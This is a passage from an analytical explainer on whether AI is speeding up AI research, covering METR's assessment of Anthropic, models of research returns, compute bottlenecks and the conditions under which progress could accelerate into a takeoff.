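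METR's case for attributing the speed-up to AI rests largely on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses the redactions alongside Anthropic's stock-market launch, which came two weeks after the report. Anthropic had an interest in appearing to speed up, but METR took no payment from the company and was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

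The estimate also depends partly on unreleased models. Including them makes it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace has otherwise not changed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could conclude this from public models alone. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

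### Why tenfold help might only double progress

By the autumn of 2026, some Anthropic staff were informally reporting a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling overall progress would require a gain of about this size. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

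Models get better through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate. For overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two count equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

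(research labour)^½ × (experimental compute)^½.

Tripling the rate without extra compute then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, she gets a range of four to nine. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour, so its agreement with the staff's twelvefold figure is less impressive than it looks. The table gives the result for three weights, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

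| Weight of labour in finding algorithms | Algorithms gave half of earlier progress | Algorithms gave two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔ | 5 times the labour | 4 times |
| ½ | 9 times | 6 times |
| ⅓ | 27 times | 16 times |

Any gain that staff reported, from fourfold to over twentyfold, would have matched some row of the table. The calculation still helps compare the published figures. A fourfold gain for researchers and a much smaller gain in the pace of progress can both be true, so it would be misleading to quote the first as the second.

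### Who found the algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

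If outsiders overestimated how much compute Anthropic was using, they gave its algorithms too little credit. But Kaplan's statement does not show who or what came up with those algorithms. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that added compute does not explain. If a new model used twice the compute of an old one but is as good as the old method would have produced with ten times as much, they credit algorithms with the remaining factor of five. That factor would be the same whether Anthropic's staff had the idea, an agent found it, or somebody read it in a rival's paper. It also includes gains from better training data. And "recent years" include a long period before agents could do much, when people must have produced nearly all of the algorithmic progress.

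Progress in algorithms also requires compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

An improvement may often have no single author. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If an agent suggests fifty changes and a researcher picks the one worth a large trial, both contributed to the improvement.

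The primer partly covers what evidence would help governments and the public track progress, and it warns that faster progress could leave people unable to measure capabilities in time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. These measurements would be welcome, but the first has the same weakness as the share of code written by AI, since AI could do most of the research at a laboratory whose progress had not sped up.

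Cunningham and colleagues ask for more direct figures, including the share of technical advances that AI produced, the training compute of models since 2024, and how research spending is split among people, experiments and agents. They found no data on the share spent on running agents. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help fill in the weights in the table above.

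Their most useful request is for a randomized trial to measure how much a more capable model helps. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same questions and budget, and compare what they find. METR's trials were so hard to run because they required people to work without AI, which this trial would not.

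## Whether the feedback is strong enough for takeoff

Even if Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, that could be a one-time gain, with better research agents doubling a laboratory's pace but not raising it further. In a takeoff, the pace keeps rising because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good's argument assumes this speedup will repeat.

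Spelled out, the argument for takeoff has four premises.

| Premise | What would support it |
|---|---|
| AI helps to improve AI | Better performance at research tasks, even from a fixed improver |
| The gains make AI better at improving AI again | A better improver |
| Each round of gains outweighs the rising difficulty of the next | An improver that gets better fast enough |
| No other input runs short | Enough chips, data and human time, whatever the improver does |

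AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which shows that AI helps to improve AI. This doesn't show that the gains feed back, because a slightly cheaper training run doesn't make Gemini better at finding the next saving unless Google DeepMind uses the money saved to train a more capable model. Training a general model can raise its test scores and its research skill together, but researchers have to check that it does. Weco's ignition test, the most direct attempt to check this for research agents, was inconclusive.

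Progress can slow down even if the improver gets better in every round, so the argument for takeoff needs a way to compare the size of those gains with the rising difficulty of making further improvements.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues compare them through algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. When A doubles, a laboratory can train an equally good model with half the compute. In a simplified version of their model,

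growth rate of A = constant × Rᷝ × A⁻ᵝ, with λ as the exponent of R.

R is research effort, which combines people, AI researchers and experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly discovery gets harder as algorithms improve. If research effort stays constant and β is above zero, growth slows.

AI closes the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capability by κ%, and that 1% more capability raises research effort by ρ%. Then 1% better algorithms change their own growth rate by about (λρκ − β)%. The growth rate rises if λρκ is greater than β, or, after dividing by β, if

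(λ/β) × ρ × κ > 1.

In words:

return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

If the product is exactly 1, algorithms keep improving at a constant percentage rate. If it is below 1, they still improve, but more and more slowly unless the laboratory adds people or chips. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. The return to research (λ/β) already accounts for rising difficulty, so a low return can cancel out a large improvement in AI's research skill.

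### The 15% threshold

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio, the return to research, is easier to find. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must just offset the growing difficulty. The return to research then equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and effort to have each tripled every year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The figure for efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining (the stage in which a language model learns to predict text), and the figure for effort from estimates of laboratory staff and AI chips.

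They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used in its assessment of Anthropic. Across past models, tripling the training compute went with a rise of about seven points. They assume that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute. If capability is the exponential of the index, so that each point multiplies it by the same factor, κ is about 6.5.

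They have almost no direct evidence about the remaining parameter, ρ, so they calculate the value it would need to reach the threshold, which is 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. This means each point on the index must add about 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research effort by 15%.

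For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggested, the gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required research effort to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points.

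The 9% is probably too high as an average. Staff may overestimate their gains, the survey was about a different model (Mythos Preview), and research effort also includes experiments. An average can also hide a rise in the gain per point. If the first eight points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the next eight produced the rest of the gain, each later point raised productivity by about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but was getting stronger.

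Their paper also describes a way to estimate ρ from spending. Older data imply that one more index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives ρ. At the high end of the range, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on running agents to reach the 15% threshold, and at the low end even the whole budget would fall just short. (The paper gives the figures but doesn't do this last calculation.) This is a weak argument against acceleration, because no laboratory's actual share is public and the range comes from dividing the results of two separate studies. It does suggest that laboratories would need to spend much more on running agents before AI could drive most of their progress.

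### How far the threshold can move

The return of 1 depends on the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of making a model, but they do not recalculate the threshold for them. The table shows the threshold recalculated for both estimates, and for sixfold as a case in between, with nothing else changed.

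| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15.4% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13.5% |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7.3% |

At sixfold, the rough estimate of 9% almost reaches the threshold, and at tenfold the estimate exceeds it. The conclusion that AI progress cannot yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on a number whose published estimates differ by a factor of two on the relevant logarithmic scale.

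However, research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold a year. If effort grew sixfold along with the algorithms, the return would again be 1 and the threshold 15%. Use of coding agents has grown especially fast. If running them takes 10% of research spending and their use grows a hundredfold in a year while all other inputs triple, research effort weighted by spending grows about 4.3-fold. With sixfold progress in algorithms, the threshold would then be 12.4% instead of 9.4%.

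Dividing the growth rates also assumes steady progress. If a laboratory's rate of progress has recently doubled, the ratio no longer equals the true return, even with perfect data on both growth rates.

### Returns to research on software

Eth and Davidson's simplest model assumes that AI systems do all the research and that progress only adds more copies of them. An algorithm that is 1% more efficient then supplies 1% more researchers, so the last two terms of the condition multiply to 1. Acceleration depends only on whether the return to research, which they call r, exceeds 1.

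An r of 1.44 means that doubling all the research done so far makes software 2¹·⁴⁴, or 2.7, times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.7 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last, so it takes 2/2.7, or about 0.74, times as long.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software. The last column of the table gives the result of the calculation above for each estimate, assuming that copies do not duplicate one another's work.

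| Software | Estimated r | 90% range | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 1.13 |
| Linear programming: finding the best plan under simple constraints | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 0.95 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 0.74 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 0.67 |
| SAT solvers: checking whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 0.17 |

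(The chess range is calculated from a standard error of 0.15.)

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports Eth and Davidson's own range as 1 to 4. Their range starts at the threshold, so they are more optimistic about acceleration than the chess result would suggest. Ho and Whitfill later estimated 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

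Part of the disagreement comes from how the estimates were made. Eth and Davidson divided the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Erdil and colleagues found that this can give badly wrong estimates. Stockfish became 55% more efficient each year while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23% a year, so division gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues instead fitted a model to the whole history, including a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, they got 0.83. For the other four fields, division gave results between 1% and 40% higher than the fitted model did. The return of 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation also comes from division.

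Chess had by far the best data. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of improvement and a count of people publishing papers in it. Their statistical method also needed starting assumptions about the likely answer. It is therefore unclear whether AI research has higher returns than chess or whether the chess estimate is just more accurate.

They also tested the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy and could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. That gives both sides of the argument less reason to be confident about how fast ideas get harder to find.

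How far r is from 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1. Suppose the first doubling of research takes a year. With r at 1.07, the tenth takes just under eight months. With r at 0.93, it takes about a year and a half. Progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second, but neither is an explosion. With r at 1.44, the tenth doubling takes about three weeks. Returns near 1 would allow many years of fairly ordinary growth, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

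### More researchers or better ones

Counting copies treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on tasks it has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do.

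Acceleration requires the returns to efficiency and capability to each be above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the work it can already do, but research is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and total research barely grows.

Efficiency on a fixed task grew about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are about 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

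Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and a little under half of that growth came from better software. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting estimate of the capability return is 3.45.

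Because the inputs are so uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. Knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

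The finding that capability is improving fast enough looks less secure. It depends on longer tasks being harder, but current agents are weakest at choosing the direction of a project, which may take a researcher only ten minutes. If 60% of the remaining human work became automatable every 131 days, more than 90% of it would become automatable within a year. Google DeepMind's report that people still steer or contribute to 88% of code changes does not fit easily with that pace, although firms may be slow to automate tasks that AI can already do.

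The model's results also depend on how far strength in some research tasks makes up for weakness in others. If people still do 5% of the tasks and nothing can make up for them, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at twenty times. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about substitution, the limit is about 2,200 times. The model may also understate the speed-up, because it treats AI becoming better than any person at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

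### Experiments and the chips to run them

Neither kind of improvement helps much if researchers, human or artificial, have to wait for chips. Tadepalli's model omits the compute needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied whether more research labour can replace that compute.

They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have bought far more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is 2, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads a laboratory to use 2% more compute per researcher. When the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute.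 If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however many AI researchers work on it.

In Whitfill and Wu's first model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible. In their second, it is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace compute at all.

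The two models define experiments differently. Experiments are measured by computation in the first, which got cheaper, and by the number of runs near the size of the largest current AI models in the second, which got more expensive because AI models grew so fast. More efficient algorithms don't help in the second case because they improve the experiments and the main training run equally, so the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can afford stays the same.

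Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models, and their data could hardly show which is right. They had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This is especially damaging for the second model, because using a single ratio fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

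The best reply to the compute objection is that good researchers need fewer large experiments. If a trial at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one full-size trial. If AI researchers got steadily better at designing small trials and reading their results, compute would limit their progress less and less. Agents have often been poor at this so far, but the stronger models in Prime Intellect's contest did better, so the reply may get more convincing as models improve.

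Compute also matters in the intermediate case, with an elasticity of exactly 1. If labour and compute count equally in research, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only about 41%. The return to research then has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. Of the five estimates that Erdil and colleagues made, only the one for SAT solvers is that high, and the later estimate for language models falls just short. (This comparison assumes that experimental compute grew about as fast as the number of researchers in the periods they studied.)

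### Improvements that need scale

Algorithms may also improve less when training runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), retrained older kinds of network with and without particular innovations and projected the results to the largest models. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year.

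Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from a period when compute was growing fast, so they may overstate what researchers could achieve without that growth. If the 9% were all of efficiency progress, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1. That is too pessimistic a forecast, because a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would still work at today's very large scale and could keep finding algorithms that suit it. It would lose only the extra benefit those algorithms would have brought at larger scales.

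Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to illustrate how compute can limit the gains from better algorithms. In the model, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute.

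They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train ever larger ones. A laboratory that could not get more chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but the historical record can't show how well it would work, since the leading laboratories never had to stop scaling up.

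### Growth spurts

The condition for acceleration can hold for a while and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to happen if AI is much better at improving some parts of model development than others.

Judging by how much time AlphaEvolve's speed-up saved, the kernel took up only about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved only that much.

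The same happens with larger parts. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. As AI repeatedly halves the compute needed for the first process, the total falls to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. It never falls below 50, even if the halvings come faster and faster. There is also a limit to how much some parts can improve. A kernel that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

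A laboratory in the middle of such a spurt could pass the 15% test and see its progress speed up for several generations, but its measurements would not show whether the acceleration would last. To judge that, the laboratory would have to know which parts AI was improving and how much further those parts could improve.

A spurt of progress need not end in a plateau if AI learns to improve the remaining part of the work before the gains from the first part run out. The linear-attention design by the GPT-6 Astra agents may be an early sign of this. To avoid a plateau, each new ability would have to arrive in time. If AI takes over new parts only occasionally, progress would come in bursts with slower periods between them.

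### When compute and data can grow

The calculations so far hold chips and data constant, but both would change over several years. More capable models can bring in more revenue to buy more chips, which help train better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this loop adds to the strength of the software loop, so together they can sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone.

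AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund much of the companies' research, so budgets also depend on what investors expect. Chips also take much longer to deliver than software. Political resistance can slow the loop further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This loop may greatly affect how far AI progress eventually goes, but it is less likely to produce a takeoff within months.

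Data could run short as well. Beren Millidge, whom they quote, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Filtering poor text out of the training data helps only once, so further gains would need a continuing supply of better data. AI systems might provide it by designing new tasks for reinforcement learning, as long as the tasks come with reliable checks. Without such checks, the tasks can become less and less valid, as R-Zero's questions did.

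### Research skill without broad ability

For the software loop to accelerate, AI has to get better at improving algorithms, but it doesn't have to get better at medicine, management or most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which feeds back into AI research, from broad capability, which affects the wider economy. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate.

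Suppose the efficiency of training doubles every year, then every six months, then every three months. Broad ability speeds up by the same factor only if each doubling adds about as much as before. If a doubling adds ten points on a test of general work at the first rate, five at the second and 2.5 at the third, the model gains ten points a year throughout, even though its algorithms are improving four times as fast by the end. This could happen if skill at general work depends on data or experience that better algorithms do not supply.

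Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably include mathematics and much of programming as well as AI research, because work in all three can be checked quickly and reliably. The results could still be very important, such as new materials found through computational chemistry, but work with slower or less certain feedback would change much less.

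The distinction also affects the 15% calculation, because the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and does not measure research skill alone. If models improve at tuning code but not at choosing research directions, the index can rise while each point becomes less useful for research. A small gain on the index could also reflect improvement in the one skill that had been limiting automated research.

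A narrow system might also discover a method that makes AI more broadly capable. Cunningham and colleagues describe, for instance, an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating a model's weights while people use it. The model could then learn skills that it had not been trained for on any benchmark. Finding such an algorithm might take the kind of inventiveness that agents have not yet shown in AI research, but a single discovery would be enough to make narrow progress much broader.
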